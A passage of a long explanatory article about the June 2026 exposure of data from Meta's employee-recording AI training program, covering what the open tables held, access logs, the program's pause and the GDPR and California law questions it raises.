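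If Meta did use Policy Zones for the recordings, the system could still have failed in several ways. Somebody has to apply the first label, and may not have done so for the recordings because they were a new kind of data. Users can also manually override the labels that the system infers for a training workflow. And engineers can stop a label from spreading when they judge that processing has made the data no longer sensitive. Without some such exception, every table derived from restricted data would be restricted too, even a daily count of messages, but a wrong judgment can leave sensitive data unprotected. Bosworth said the data was in a transformed state, so somebody may have believed that the transformation had removed the sensitive parts. That is only a guess, and a missing label would explain the exposure just as well.

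Policy Zones also changes what happens when a label is missing. Under the older approach, sensitive data was kept in a separate part of the warehouse, where a misplaced copy might have stayed among people with clearance. Policy Zones lets engineers keep restricted and unrestricted data side by side, which Meta presents as an advantage. This is more convenient, and probably safer when the labels are right, but data with a missing label is protected only by its ordinary ACL, and in June the ACLs were wrong.

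In October, four months after the exposure, *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) described the shared software through which Meta now applies such rules across hundreds of its systems. The software checks data when a program tries to access it, billions of times a second. Some of its modules can block access, while others only record it. A module that only recorded access would have logged the researcher's job but left the tables open. The engineers also write that manual privacy audits can go out of sync as systems change. The researcher probably created the tables after Meta had completed the program's privacy review, in which case the review had the same weakness.

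Meta's tools for helping employees find data could worsen the effects of a wrong permission setting. In 2025, Meta was developing an AI agent that may suggest an unrestricted table with similar contents when an employee runs into a restricted one. This is useful as long as the permissions are correct. In the fictional example, the agent might have suggested typed_text to an employee whom the list had just kept out of recordings_raw. Nobody has reported that this happened with the program's data.

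## What the exposed records contained and who could read them

Public knowledge of what the open tables contained comes from one short list, which Reuters saw in internal documentation. eWeek reproduced its wording: "full prompts and transcriptions", "private conversations", "people & performance data" and "DSS sensitivity ratings (1-4)". *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* (Rollet and Dixit, 2026) describes a screenshot naming private conversations, performance data and transcriptions. Landymore attributes much the same list to the security notice of Monday, June 22.

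The reports agree on the categories of data exposed, but the outlets probably saw the same text, so their reports don't count as separate confirmations. Meta's spokesperson confirmed the incident in a statement that did not mention the categories. The list of categories is also probably rough, because no engineer could have read 45,000 tables in a few days. Whoever wrote it must have relied on table and column names, or on a sample. The list gives no quantities, and a single performance review would have been enough to put performance data on it.

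### Full prompts and transcriptions

Landymore takes the prompts to be what employees typed into AI tools, which is the natural reading because the recorded applications included Metamate, Meta's AI assistant. Such prompts can be revealing because people paste other text into them. A manager who wants help softening a difficult email, for example, will often paste in the whole email, including the name of the person it is about.

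Some of the prompts may also have come from Meta's own processing. If the company used a second AI model to describe the recorded screens, each request to that model was also a prompt. If those requests were stored in full, they would contain whatever employees had on their screens, including things they had never given an assistant. Bosworth's remark that the misplaced data had been transformed fits this explanation slightly better, but it doesn't rule out the simpler one.

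"Transcriptions" usually means speech turned into text, but none of the published accounts describes the program as recording sound. A meeting transcript could still have entered the data if an employee opened it on her screen or pasted it into an assistant. The engineer may also have meant text that software read from screenshots or assembled from keystrokes. A meeting transcript would affect more people because it contains the words of everyone who spoke, including any colleagues in countries where Meta did not install the tool.

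### Private conversations

Private messages are the easiest category to account for, because Meta had told employees in advance that the tool would capture chats and emails, as Paul and Sterling reported. "Private" probably means that the messages went to particular people instead of an open channel. If so, most would have been about work, but they could still be sensitive. The recording covered the weeks around the May layoffs, when many employees must have been telling each other what they thought of their managers and whether they were looking for another job. The tool could also have captured messages from people outside Meta, such as job applicants or suppliers, if a US employee had their emails on screen.

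No outlet appears to have published or described an exposed chat. The screenshots that Rollet and Dixit describe are about the incident and employees' reactions to it. It is therefore unclear whether the tables held whole threads or fragments, such as half a message visible when the tool took a snapshot. The lack of published chats is only weak evidence that few people looked, because an employee who had opened a colleague's messages would have had good reasons not to send them to a reporter. For example, Meta's logs might show who had opened them.

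### People and performance data

"People data" in the notice most likely means information about employees, and "performance data" most likely means assessments of their work. Many companies call their personnel department "People", and at Meta, according to the staff petition, "people data reviews" are the checks required before the company processes employee data. Rollet and Dixit also describe the performance data as employees' data, though the term could in principle refer to the performance of laptops, since employees had complained about battery life.

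If a manager wrote a review in a recorded application, or an employee asked an assistant to improve her self-assessment, some of that text would have entered the data without their meaning it to. The tables would then have held scattered pieces of reviews.

Accidental inclusion is enough to explain the entry on the list, and no outlet has reported that Meta deliberately added records from its personnel systems. Somebody could have done so, for example to give more weight to demonstrations by highly rated engineers, which would fit Zuckerberg's argument that models learn from watching smart people. That would be more serious, because the tables would then have contained many employees' ratings in an organized form.

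Meta's promise never to use the recordings for performance assessments was about what the company would do with the data, so the presence of performance data does not show that Meta broke it. But while the tables were open, a manager could have looked for material about someone on her team, even if Meta had not decided to use the recordings that way.

### DSS sensitivity ratings

None of the published accounts explains what DSS stands for. The ratings appear to measure how sensitive data is, though it isn't clear whether 1 or 4 is the most sensitive. They are separate from the incident's SEV 2 grade.

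The engineer may have meant that the tables included a numerical rating for each record. eWeek reads the list this way and counts ratings among the exposed records. The engineer may instead have meant that the exposed data covered every level of the scale, in which case it included some of the material that Meta considers most sensitive.

A column of sensitivity ratings would help anyone who was snooping, though the ratings alone would reveal little. Most rows in a table of computer activity are probably dull, but a short query could return only the records rated most sensitive. The ratings would also mean that Meta had already classified those records as sensitive when misconfigured permissions left them open to everyone.

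### The remark about tax and medical records

Some coverage also listed tax and medical records among the exposed data. Quartz included them in the information made broadly accessible, "per one employee's account", which appears to be an internal comment that Reuters quoted. The employee wrote of having opened personal tax and medical information on a work computer, "as have many thousands of employees", but did not claim to have found such records in the tables. eWeek notes that nobody has confirmed they were there.

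Details from a tax form could have ended up in an open table only if an employee viewed the form after the recording began, in an application or on a website that Meta had listed. The tool would also have had to take a snapshot while the form was on screen or log what the employee typed into it, and the processing that produced the misplaced tables would have had to keep those details.

A hospital's patient portal was probably not on the list of work-related sites, so the tool may never have recorded much of what the employee described. But Gmail was on the list, so the tool could have captured a tax form that an employee previewed there.

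The tool very likely captured somebody's tax or medical details during two months of recording, but it is unknown whether any of them reached the exposed tables. Business Standard also mentions passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Employees worried that the tool could capture these, but there is no published report that they were in the exposed data.

### Whether the data was "dissociated" from identities

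Meta had promised to "dissociate" the recordings from employees' identities. That promise is hard to reconcile with tables of private conversations and performance data, at least as most employees would have understood it.

The simplest way to dissociate a recording is to delete the employee's name and staff number from it and put a random code in their place. The rows below are invented, but they show what this does and doesn't achieve:

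| Code | Text |
| --- | --- |
| 7f3a | Sorry Dana, I'll miss Thursday's planning meeting, I have a hospital appointment |
| 7f3a | Self-review: I led the move of the billing service to the new servers |
| 7f3a | Please keep this to yourself, but I'm interviewing somewhere else |

No column contains the writer's name, but anyone on Dana's team knows who missed Thursday's planning meeting, and the shared code links that person to the job interview. If Meta had used a new code for each session, or no code, the rows would be harder to connect. The self-review would still identify its writer, because only one person led that move.

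An outsider would find it difficult to work out whose records these were, but colleagues know each other's projects, absences and ways of writing. Dissociation therefore protected employees least from their coworkers, who were the people able to open the tables in June.

Meta's statement may still have been literally true. The company may have counted only the account details stored with each recording as identifying information, not the names people use in their messages. It may also have removed identities after the processing stage that produced the open tables. But the statement would have been false for those tables if somebody had deliberately attached personnel records to individual recordings.

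If dissociation really prevents Meta from looking up one person's records, as the company told staff, Meta cannot easily tell an employee whether her messages were in the open tables. It might still be able to list everyone who opened a table.

### Exposure and access

The tables were exposed, meaning that people with no need to see them could open them. Meta's reassurances in June were about whether any person or program had actually done so, and the company did not deny the exposure. In *Meta Pauses AI Training Scheme Over Employee Data Access*, Turner writes more cautiously that some data had "potentially" been left accessible to anyone inside the company. The engineer's notice was firmer, and by Kasriel's account Meta had to restrict access twice, which leaves little doubt that the data had been open.

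After the May layoffs, roughly 70,000 employees could have opened the tables. Contractors may have been able to as well. *Meta Mines Its Workers*, by rokosbas, says Meta also recorded its contingent workers, but no outlet has reported whether they could read the tables.

Far fewer people probably looked at the records. An employee would have had to know a table's name or come across it among the millions in Meta's warehouse, and many employees never query the warehouse. But this was some of the most talked-about data at Meta, and several employees had already gone through the tool's log files because they were concerned about what it collected. The number of unintended readers was probably small but not zero, since the engineer who filed the notice had presumably opened at least a few tables to find out what they contained.

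On June 22, the day the engineer filed the notice, Meta said it had "no indication at this time" of data being "improperly accessed." That statement does not rule out improper access. Investigators could by then have checked the logs thoroughly and found nothing, or they could have barely started.

The word "improperly" narrows the statement further, because it excludes cases such as an engineer opening a table to confirm that everyone could read it. The settings gave all staff access, so the logs would have recorded every reading as permitted. Someone would have to establish why a person looked at the records before calling that access improper.

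Two other reassurances are weaker than they sound. The "incensed" employee reported seeing no evidence of malicious access, but Rollet and Dixit do not report what evidence the employee had examined, and most staff presumably cannot see which tables their colleagues have queried. Bosworth said Meta did not suspect foul play, but he was referring to how the data came to be in the wrong place. Even if a researcher misplaces data innocently, somebody else can still read it out of curiosity or for worse reasons.

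Bosworth also promised employees that Meta would trace every access to the data, according to WIRED. If Meta kept that promise, it should know much more than it has said publicly.

### What access logs can establish

Meta counted internal access to exposed data in an earlier case. KrebsOnSecurity (2019) reported that the company, then called Facebook, had stored users' passwords in readable text, in archives dating back to 2012. An insider said access logs showed some 2,000 engineers or developers making about nine million queries for data containing the passwords.

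Logs can therefore show how many accounts and queries were involved, even for a very large system, but they are less useful for working out what anyone read. An engineer investigating a crash might have retrieved thousands of lines of data containing passwords without noticing any. The figures average about 4,500 queries per person. Spread over seven years, that is still two or three every working day, so scheduled programs probably ran many of them for the engineers.

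The result also depends on what the company counts. The same insider told KrebsOnSecurity that Facebook was trying to reduce its estimate of affected users by counting only data still in its warehouse. A similar rule in 2026 would leave out any table that an automated job had created and deleted before the inquiry began, even if someone had read it.

The fictional table typed_text from the previous section, which held sentences assembled from employees' key presses, can show the difficulty in more detail. Suppose its access log contains these four entries:

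| Entry in the log | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A search program reads every row at 2 a.m. | A program processed all the text | Whether anyone later found a message through the search tool |
| Maria's account reads ten rows | The system sent ten rows to her account | Whether she read them or only checked the column names |
| Tom's account reads all rows that mention a colleague, Dana | Somebody using his account looked for one person | Why he looked |
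| Lena's account copies the whole table into a new one | Another copy exists | Who has read the copy |

Tom's query looks the most like snooping, but investigators can recognize it only if the log keeps the text of the query. If the log records just the account, the time and the table, his entry looks the same as Maria's. Even with the full text, they would have to ask him why he ran the query, because he might be Dana's manager or might be helping her find out whether her messages were exposed.

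The search program's entry covers every row, but people may have seen none of them. Most of the real log is probably like this, since automated jobs also leave entries whenever they read one table and write the next. AI agents make it even harder to tell what a person saw. If Maria asks an agent to find her a useful dataset, it may open a dozen tables under her account, and the log will then link her to conversations that never appeared on her screen.

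Lena's copy causes the most trouble. When her teammates open it, the log records the new table's name, so a search for typed_text will miss those reads. Investigators have to find the copy, check who read it, and do the same for any further copies. Meta's maps of its data flows could help them find these copies as long as the data stays in the warehouse.

If Lena downloads the rows to her laptop, the warehouse log won't show what she does with them afterward. The data security software on Meta's computers might record the download, but it would be much harder to find out whether she later showed the file to a friend or photographed her screen. A program can also sometimes read the files underneath a Hive table without querying Hive, so investigators would also need the storage system's logs.

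The monitoring program could itself have recorded some employees reading the exposed records. If a US employee opened one of the tables in a listed application, the tool may have taken a snapshot of her screen, including her colleagues' messages. The snapshot would be better evidence of what she saw than any query log, but it would also be a new copy of the messages. If Meta had separated the snapshot from her identity as promised, investigators would have trouble linking it to her.

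Meta had promised to limit the raw data to a few engineers. If there was a similarly short list for the processed tables, investigators could set aside those people and the program's own jobs, then examine every other account in the logs. This would give them a fairly reliable list of accounts that had queried the data, provided Meta had kept the logs for the whole period. They would have much more difficulty determining who had read a colleague's messages, or showing that nobody had.

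### The inquiry

Meta has not published any findings on who read the data or how long it was open. When Bosworth's interview came out, The Next Web wrote that the investigation was still going on, and Business Standard's mid-September account mentions no result. The public does not know whether anyone read the data besides the people who found and reported the problem. Meta may know more and may have told its employees, since most of what it said about the incident in June went to them first and became public only when somebody passed it to a reporter.

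## The pause and what has become of the program since

Meta announced the pause on Monday, June 22, the day the engineer filed the security notice. Business Insider (2026) first reported the pause. Meta told WIRED about it before telling its own staff, so some employees probably learned from the press that the company would stop recording them.

### Monday, June 22

A source told Paul and Singh that the tool was still running on Monday afternoon. Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, said the pause was rolling out and would take time to reach everyone.

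Meta did not explain the delay, but there is an ordinary explanation. The tool ran on each employee's laptop, so every laptop probably had to receive an instruction to stop, and a closed laptop can't receive one until its owner opens it. Meta might have been able to act faster by having its servers reject new recordings, but nobody has reported whether it did. During the delay, the tool could have captured the messages in which employees complained about the leak.

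The exposure seems to have mattered more than the protests did in Meta's decision to halt the program. Employees had objected for two months, and Meta had responded with 30-minute pauses and a few exemptions. It halted the program within a day of the notice. But Meta had known about the problem since Thursday, and by Monday its first fix had failed, critical posts were filling the internal forums and reporters were asking questions. Any of these could have been the deciding factor.

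Clayton defended the program while announcing that Meta was pausing it during an investigation. "We have carefully designed this program with privacy safeguards," she told reporters, adding that Meta had no indication so far of improper access. Her statement is compatible with Bosworth's admission to employees that the implementation had fallen short of the privacy review, since Meta could have designed the program well and carried it out badly. It is still a weak defense, because employees had asked in April what would protect the data in practice, and a design that Meta did not follow could not protect it.

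### How employees reacted

One employee replied to the security notice by asking for a deeper investigation. According to Paul and Singh, the employee wrote that staff had been told the data would be "only used for valid business purposes after aggressive filtering". Filtering is a stronger safeguard than restricted access because it protects people even when the permissions are wrong. If Meta had removed private messages before the researcher received the data, opening the tables to everyone would have done much less harm. Since the tables did contain private conversations, the filter must have missed them, been planned for a later stage, or never been meant to remove them.

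Other employees made jokes. One posted a picture of Jim Halpert, from the sitcom *The Office*, holding a sign that read "0 days since our last nonsense", a play on factory signs that count the days since the last accident. Landymore calls the reactions "unequivocally critical". That is probably a fair description of the posts that reached reporters, but employees who didn't mind the program had little reason to post about it or share screenshots.

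The people who spoke to the BBC were unhappy about more than the leak. A current employee said, "I've never seen morale here so bad." Someone who had recently left after several years called the company's direction "exhausting and depressing" and said its reorganizations and spending to catch up on AI felt like "chasing your tail". Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion in 2026 while laying off thousands of people.

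These comments come from only a few anonymous people, but Bosworth said much the same from management's side. *Meta paused AI training on employee keystrokes* reports that he told an internal meeting morale was "probably one of the worst it's ever been" in the company's two decades. It is hard to tell how much MCI contributed, because the layoffs and the forced moves to AI projects came in the same few months. The program did attract some resentment of its own. According to The Next Web, one office nicknamed it the "Employee Data Extraction Factory".

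The pause also fell short of what the program's opponents wanted. After the June concessions, they had demanded that Zuckerberg and his leadership team "scrap MCI entirely, immediately, forever", Business Standard reported. Meta had stopped the recording, but a spokesman told the BBC that the program was "on pause for now".

### Kasriel's condition for a restart

Stephane Kasriel told employees on Monday that Meta would re-enable MCI only when it was "confident in the effectiveness of our data protection controls". Meta declined to say how long that might take.

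The condition is sensible but vague. Kasriel did not name a test the controls would have to pass, or anyone outside the company who would check them. He had used the same word on June 2, when he told staff that Meta was "confident" in its launch protections. Sixteen days later the company discovered that those protections had failed. Employees had reason to ask what Meta would do differently this time.

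The condition would have been more convincing if it had specified checks. For example, Meta could use an ordinary employee's account to try to open every table derived from the recordings, and repeat the test each morning for a few weeks. One successful test would not be enough, because automated jobs keep creating new tables and Meta had already seen one repair fail. Meta could also plant a harmless fake message in the recordings and search the warehouse for copies. If a copy turned up in a table the engineers did not know about, their list would be incomplete.

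Kasriel's condition was also only about security. An employee who objected to being recorded at all would have gained nothing from better permissions.

He also said, according to Ramirez (2026) in *Meta Stops Employee Tracking Program Over Security Concerns*, that Meta had already gathered enough data to evaluate the program's long-term value, a remark that has received less attention. This is a secondhand paraphrase, so his exact words may have been more cautious. Ramirez takes it as a hint that Meta might reconsider the program after the investigation, whereas Landymore describes the company as ready to resume once it had settled the problem. Both readings are possible, because a company can fix the controls and then decide that it doesn't need the recordings.

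The claim is easy to believe. If only 10,000 employees were recorded for five hours a day over 40 working days, Meta would have two million hours of recordings, compared with the roughly 55 hours of expert video in CUA-Suite. Most of Meta's recordings would be repetitive, and they would lack the careful labels of a research dataset, but there would be plenty to experiment with.

### How Meta could judge the program's value

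The usual way to find out whether a dataset helps is to train two copies of the same model, one with the data and one without, and give both the same tasks. The numbers below are invented. Suppose the copy trained without the recordings completes 41 percent of 500 office tasks, and the copy trained with them completes 44 percent. That looks like a gain, but with 500 tasks each score has a standard error of

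√(0.41 × 0.59 / 500) ≈ 0.022,

or about 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points if they are independent, so a gain of 3 points could easily be luck. With 5,000 tasks the standard error of the difference falls to about 1 point, and the same gain would be fairly good evidence that the recordings helped.

This test would tell Meta whether the existing recordings were useful. To decide whether to record more, it would have to train further copies on, say, a quarter and a half of the data:

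| Share of the recordings used | Tasks completed if more data keeps helping | Tasks completed if the data is repetitive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41% | 41% |
| A quarter | 42% | 43.5% |
| A half | 43% | 43.9% |
| All | 44% | 44% |

The full dataset adds three points in both cases, but in the right-hand column nearly all of the gain comes from the first quarter, and another two months of recording would add very little.

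Bosworth's remark in late June that repetitive data "gets collapsed into one example" suggests that he expected something like the right-hand column. If he was right, the pause set Meta back less than it appeared to, because the company could keep learning from the data it already had.

He also said the repetition was why Meta let employees opt out, and that it had added "expanded opt-outs" a couple of weeks after the launch. Kasriel's June 2 memo had instead cited employees' concerns, and the reported changes came about six weeks after the launch. Both reasons may have played a part, since a company can more easily give in to complaints about data it doesn't much need.

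Bosworth also called the option an "infinite pause", although the button announced in June paused recording for only 30 minutes. He may have meant that employees could keep pressing it, or Meta may have later removed the limit. The Next Web treats his remark as a softening of the earlier policy.

### The program's status by September

In mid-September, Business Standard cited a newer Business Insider report that the program was still suspended two months after Meta halted it. Two months after June 22 is late August, so this may describe the situation a few weeks before the article appeared. Meta said it had suspended the program, not permanently cancelled it, and indicated that participation would be optional if MCI came back.

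That would be a much larger concession than the ones in June. It would address the complaint of the employee who told the BBC that people were angry because the tracking "was forced on us". Its effect would depend on the default setting. If recording were off by default, Meta would get data only from employees who chose to take part. If it were on by default, many would stay in the program because they were busy or had missed the announcement. Some might also worry about how their managers would see a refusal, particularly so soon after layoffs.

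Optional participation would have the same weakness for chats as the pause button. If Dana declines and Maria accepts, the tool can still capture everything Dana sends to Maria. Meta could avoid this by leaving mail and chat out of the program, or by recording a conversation only when everyone in it had volunteered. No published account mentions either plan.

Relying on volunteers could make the training data better or worse. The people who agree may be mostly engineers who like working on AI, and their work is probably already overrepresented. But Meta could invite people from jobs it had little data on, such as accountants and recruiters, to demonstrate particular tasks. That would provide the variety Bosworth wanted with far less recording, though it would be more like the paid demonstrations that Zuckerberg considered inferior.

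The September account does not mention a replacement program. It also can't show what Meta did in the autumn, so it is unclear whether the suspension was still in effect in December 2026.

### What happens to the recordings

A pause stops new recording, but Meta already had two months of data, and The Next Web noted in July that Bosworth had not said what would happen to it. His remark about "locking the whole thing down" suggests that Meta kept the data and restricted access to it.

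Keeping the data for a while was reasonable because investigators needed the tables to work out what had been open to staff, and deleting them in June would have destroyed some of the evidence. That reason weakens once the investigation ends, and Meta has not published a date for deleting any of the data.

Even a promise to delete the recordings could mean several things, because the data exists in more than one form:

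| Meta's decision | What disappears | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause the recording | Nothing already collected | Original recordings, processed copies and any models trained on them |
| Delete the original recordings | Snapshots and logs of clicks and keystrokes | Processed copies and trained models |
| Delete the processed copies as well | The stored text and images | Trained models |
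| Withdraw the trained models too | Whatever those models learned from the recordings | Test results showing which data was useful |

The second decision would not have helped much with the June leak because, according to Bosworth, the misplaced data had been transformed. An employee who wanted her messages gone would need Meta to delete the processed copies too.

Trained models are harder to deal with because training spreads the influence of each example over a huge number of parameters, so engineers can't simply delete the message about a hospital appointment. The most reliable remedy is to return to a version of the model saved before it was trained on the recordings and repeat the later training without them. That is cheap for a small experimental model but can be very expensive for a large one. The masking that Meta promised in April, if it worked, should make a model less likely to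 repeat anyone's messages.

By September, Meta had still not said whether it had trained any model on the data, but some signs suggest that the work had gone beyond collection. A researcher was already processing the data when it ended up in the wrong place. Bosworth also said Meta had realized after the launch that it needed variety. It could have learned this from a training experiment, but also from looking through the recordings or from other research. If Kasriel did say that there was enough data to evaluate the program, the most direct way to do so is to train a model.

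Meta therefore probably trained at least a small test model on the recordings, before or after the pause. The recordings are less likely to have reached a model the public uses by June 22, because two months is a short time to collect, process and test them and add them to the training of a major release. Meta could still have used them in a later model while the program remained suspended.

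## Whether the exposure broke privacy or data-breach law

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly ruled on whether MCI or the June exposure was lawful. The two questions are separate, because Meta could have recorded the messages legally and still broken the law by leaving them open to the whole company. Collecting them could also have been illegal regardless of how well Meta protected them.

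In California, Meta had fairly wide freedom to record its employees, and the exposure alone probably did not oblige it to notify anyone. European law is stricter about both recording and notification. Under the Irish regulator's interpretation of that law, the exposure was probably a breach if the open tables contained messages from staff in Europe, even if nobody read them.

### Messages from staff in Europe

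Meta did not install the tool in Europe, but the tool could still record what people there wrote. Paul and Sterling reported in May that Meta had told staff in a question-and-answer document that if an employee abroad chatted with or emailed a recorded US colleague, "that activity would be captured". Arnold said Meta had notified employees outside the US that the tool was on their colleagues' computers. A European customer who emailed a US account manager probably received no such notice.

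The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data and to tell people what it collects. It also limits the reuse of data for new purposes. Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at the privacy group NOYB, told Reuters that MCI might violate that limit. She said employees had written their messages to do their jobs, and that feeding a chat into an AI model was "incompatible with that initial purpose".

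The GDPR allows some reuse of personal data. Under Article 6(4), a company must consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the original one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect people, and what safeguards exist. Most of these factors count against Meta. An employee in Dublin who answers a colleague's question doesn't expect her reply to train an agent that may later do part of her job. Meta's best argument was probably its safeguards, such as removing identities and restricting access, but that argument became much weaker when the access restrictions failed in June.

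Health information is a bigger problem for Meta. The GDPR bans its use unless one of a few exceptions applies, and a company's business interests are not among them. Even a brief mention of someone's health can count. In 2003 the EU's highest court held in *Lindqvist* that a web page mentioning a colleague's injured foot contained health data, so a message about a hospital appointment would very likely qualify too. The obvious exception is explicit consent, and nothing suggests that Meta asked employees abroad for it.

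Meta could argue that the GDPR doesn't apply, because the recording took place in the US. Sardeli said that much could depend on whether the capture of European data was "incidental" or amounted to monitoring. This matters because the GDPR covers companies outside the EU when they monitor the behavior of people inside it. But it also covers data that a company uses in connection with the activities of its European offices. Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin, so the GDPR might apply even if Meta was not monitoring anyone in Europe.

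Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that the tool's "primary purpose" did not include collecting EU employees' data or recording what was on screens. A DPC spokesperson passed this on to Paul and Sterling without elaborating. The claim may well be true, and it would help Meta argue that it was not monitoring Europeans. But it is a weak general defense, because the GDPR has no blanket exemption for personal data that a company collects as a side effect, and Meta's document shows that it knew in advance that the tool would capture such messages.

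Johnny Ryan, who directs the Enforce unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, called it "essential" that the DPC investigate. He said the case mattered to "every employee in every sector where they could be replaced". The DPC had not opened a formal investigation by June 1, according to The Next Web's *Meta's employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026). These positions all predate the exposure, so they concern the recording, not the security failure.

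### Why data left open to colleagues can be a breach

The GDPR uses the word "breach" more broadly than Bosworth did when he said there had been none. Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" it. The definition does not require an outsider or a deliberate act.

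It is less obvious whether it requires a reader. The DPC addressed this in its 2024 decision on the user passwords that Meta had stored in readable text. Meta had argued that this was not a personal data breach, and its investigation had found no evidence of any employee accessing the passwords. The DPC disagreed. Matheson's *DPC Adopts Broad Interpretation of Definition of "Personal Data Breach"*, an analysis by an Irish law firm, sets out the regulator's reasoning:

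- There was a security failure, because Meta had broken its own rule that passwords must be encrypted, and staff could have linked the readable ones to user accounts.
- There was unauthorized disclosure or access, because employees with no authorization could have opened the passwords. The data did not have to leave the company, and the DPC did not have to identify anyone who had seen it.
- There was also a loss of data, because Meta had lost control of the passwords and did not know they were stored that way.

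The June exposure fits this reasoning closely. Meta had fallen short of its own privacy review, every employee could open the tables, and the company apparently did not know this until June 18. If the DPC applied the same test, it could find a breach even though no one is known to have read the tables.

This conclusion is uncertain for two reasons. First, it depends on the tables having contained personal data that the GDPR protects. They probably did, since they held private conversations and Meta has many employees in Europe who write to US colleagues, but nobody has confirmed it. Second, Meta appealed against the password decision, partly on the ground that the DPC had misread the definition, and the appeal was still pending when Matheson described it in early 2025. If the courts side with Meta, a regulator might need evidence that somebody opened the data.

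Articles 5(1)(f) and 32 of the GDPR require security appropriate to the risk, so a breach caused by an honest mistake in an otherwise well-run system isn't necessarily a violation. In the password case, Meta had software to keep readable passwords out of its logs but had not applied it directly to the server for Facebook Lite, a slimmed-down version of the app. The DPC considered this a serious and systemic failure. Meta could face the same criticism over MCI if it had tools such as Policy Zones and did not use them on the recordings. Its position would be better if it did use them and a researcher found an unusual way around them.

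The security failure also drew the largest fine in that case. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* lists €75 million for it, €8 million for failing to report the breach in time, and €8 million for failing to document two breaches.

### The 72-hour rule

Under Article 33, a company must report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. It does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

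Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, a company counts as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. If Meta reached that point on Thursday, June 18, the deadline fell on or soon after Sunday, June 21, around the time the engineer filed the notice. Meta could argue that it did not know on Thursday whether any European data was involved. But the GDPR lets a company send a first report and add the details later, so an unfinished investigation is not a good reason to wait.

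No published account says whether Meta reported the exposure to the DPC. Companies normally make such reports in confidence, so the lack of news doesn't show that Meta failed to do so.

Meta might instead have decided that the exposure was unlikely to harm anyone. It argued this about the passwords, which only employees bound by confidentiality agreements could have opened. The DPC rejected that argument because passwords are sensitive, many people were affected, and the possible consequences included identity theft.

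A stolen chat is less useful to a fraudster than a password, and the June leak probably affected far fewer people than the tens of millions of Facebook users in the earlier case. But it is worse for colleagues to see private messages than strangers' passwords. A manager may care a lot about a message in which a member of his team mentions an illness or a job interview, whereas an engineer has little reason to care about a stranger's password.

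In one example from the board's guidelines, a company did not need to notify anyone. An insurance agent received a spreadsheet whose faulty settings let him see details of about two dozen customers who were not his. He was the only recipient, was bound by professional secrecy, and reported the mistake. The company could contain the error because it knew who had the file. Meta would have had a harder time showing that the risk was low, because it had left thousands of tables open to tens of thousands of people.

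Even when a company doesn't have to report a breach, it must record what happened, the effects and its response. The DPC can ask for that record, which would show how Meta assessed the exposure in June and whether it considered employees in Europe.

### Recording employees in the United States

US workers have few protections against surveillance by their employers, as Paul and Sterling note. The main federal law on intercepting messages, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, allows interception when one party to the communication consents. Courts have often found consent when an employer announced the monitoring and the employee kept using the system. Meta announced MCI before recording, so it would probably argue that employees had consented. Employees could reply that consent means little when nobody can opt out, but they had no general right under federal law to refuse monitoring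 on a company laptop.

The National Labor Relations Act, which the petition cited, restricts employers' spying on workers who are organizing over their working conditions. A tool that records chats could capture employees discussing the petition. That might support a complaint if Meta had used the recordings to watch the organizers, but no account suggests that it did, and nobody has reported a charge before the federal labor board over the program.

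Some states add their own requirements. New York, where Meta has offices, requires employers to give new hires written notice of electronic monitoring and obtain their acknowledgment, but doesn't give employees the right to stop the monitoring.

The wiretapping law in California, where Meta is based, goes further and generally requires the consent of everyone in a conversation. A job applicant who emails a Meta recruiter might therefore object that she never agreed to have her message recorded. But one of the law's main provisions covers messages intercepted in transit, and Meta could answer that its tool captured the email after it had arrived and appeared on the recruiter's screen.

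The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied fully to employees since January 2023, despite its name. It requires a company to tell employees what it collects and why, to collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for that purpose, and to protect the data with reasonable security. They can ask to see, correct or delete their data, with exceptions. The law also treats the contents of emails and text messages as sensitive unless the company is the intended recipient. Regulations that took effect in January 2026 require companies to do a risk assessment before many new uses of sensitive data.

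The requirement to collect only what is necessary seems the most promising basis for a challenge. Meta said it wanted examples of people using menus and shortcuts, and it could have collected many of those without recording private chats. The company would probably answer that an agent must also learn to handle email and messages. No California authority has publicly decided the question in MCI's case.

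The law does not generally require a company to link data back to a person if it doesn't keep the data in identifiable form. That may be why Meta thought it could refuse to look up or delete "dissociated" recordings, though the argument is harder to make about a chat that names the people in it. An employee who disagreed could complain to the state's privacy agency or attorney general, but usually could not sue, because the law lets individuals sue only over certain narrowly defined data breaches.

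### California's breach-notification law

California requires a company to notify residents when an unauthorized person has acquired their unencrypted personal information, or when the company reasonably believes so. This test is narrower than the DPC's because it depends on whether someone acquired the data, not just on whether an open table made that possible.

It also covers only certain kinds of information. A person's name counts when it appears with, for example, a Social Security number, a bank account number with its access code, or medical information. A username with its password counts too. An employee's chat about her medical treatment might therefore require notification, but a complaint about her manager would not. If the tool recorded the clipboard, as employees claimed in May, some copied passwords could also qualify.

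An exception covers employees who acquire the information in good faith and for the company's purposes, as long as they don't misuse it or disclose it further without authorization. Without the exception, an engineer who found exposed data while repairing a database could trigger a notification.

Since January 2026, companies have generally had 30 days after discovering a breach to notify the people affected. If the exposure met the legal definition of a breach and the period began on June 18, Meta had until July 18. Nobody has reported that Meta sent such notices.

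In this fictional example, the legal result depends heavily on who reads the chat. Dana lives in California and works for Meta there, and Niamh works for Meta in Dublin. In a chat that shows both their names, they compare their treatment for back pain. The tool on Dana's laptop records the chat, which ends up in a table that all staff can open. Tom, a colleague in California, has no need to see it.

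| What Tom does | Niamh, under the GDPR | Dana, under California's notification law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He could open the chat but never does | Probably a breach, if the DPC's interpretation holds. Meta must record it and report it unless harm is unlikely | No duty to notify her, if nobody else opened it either |
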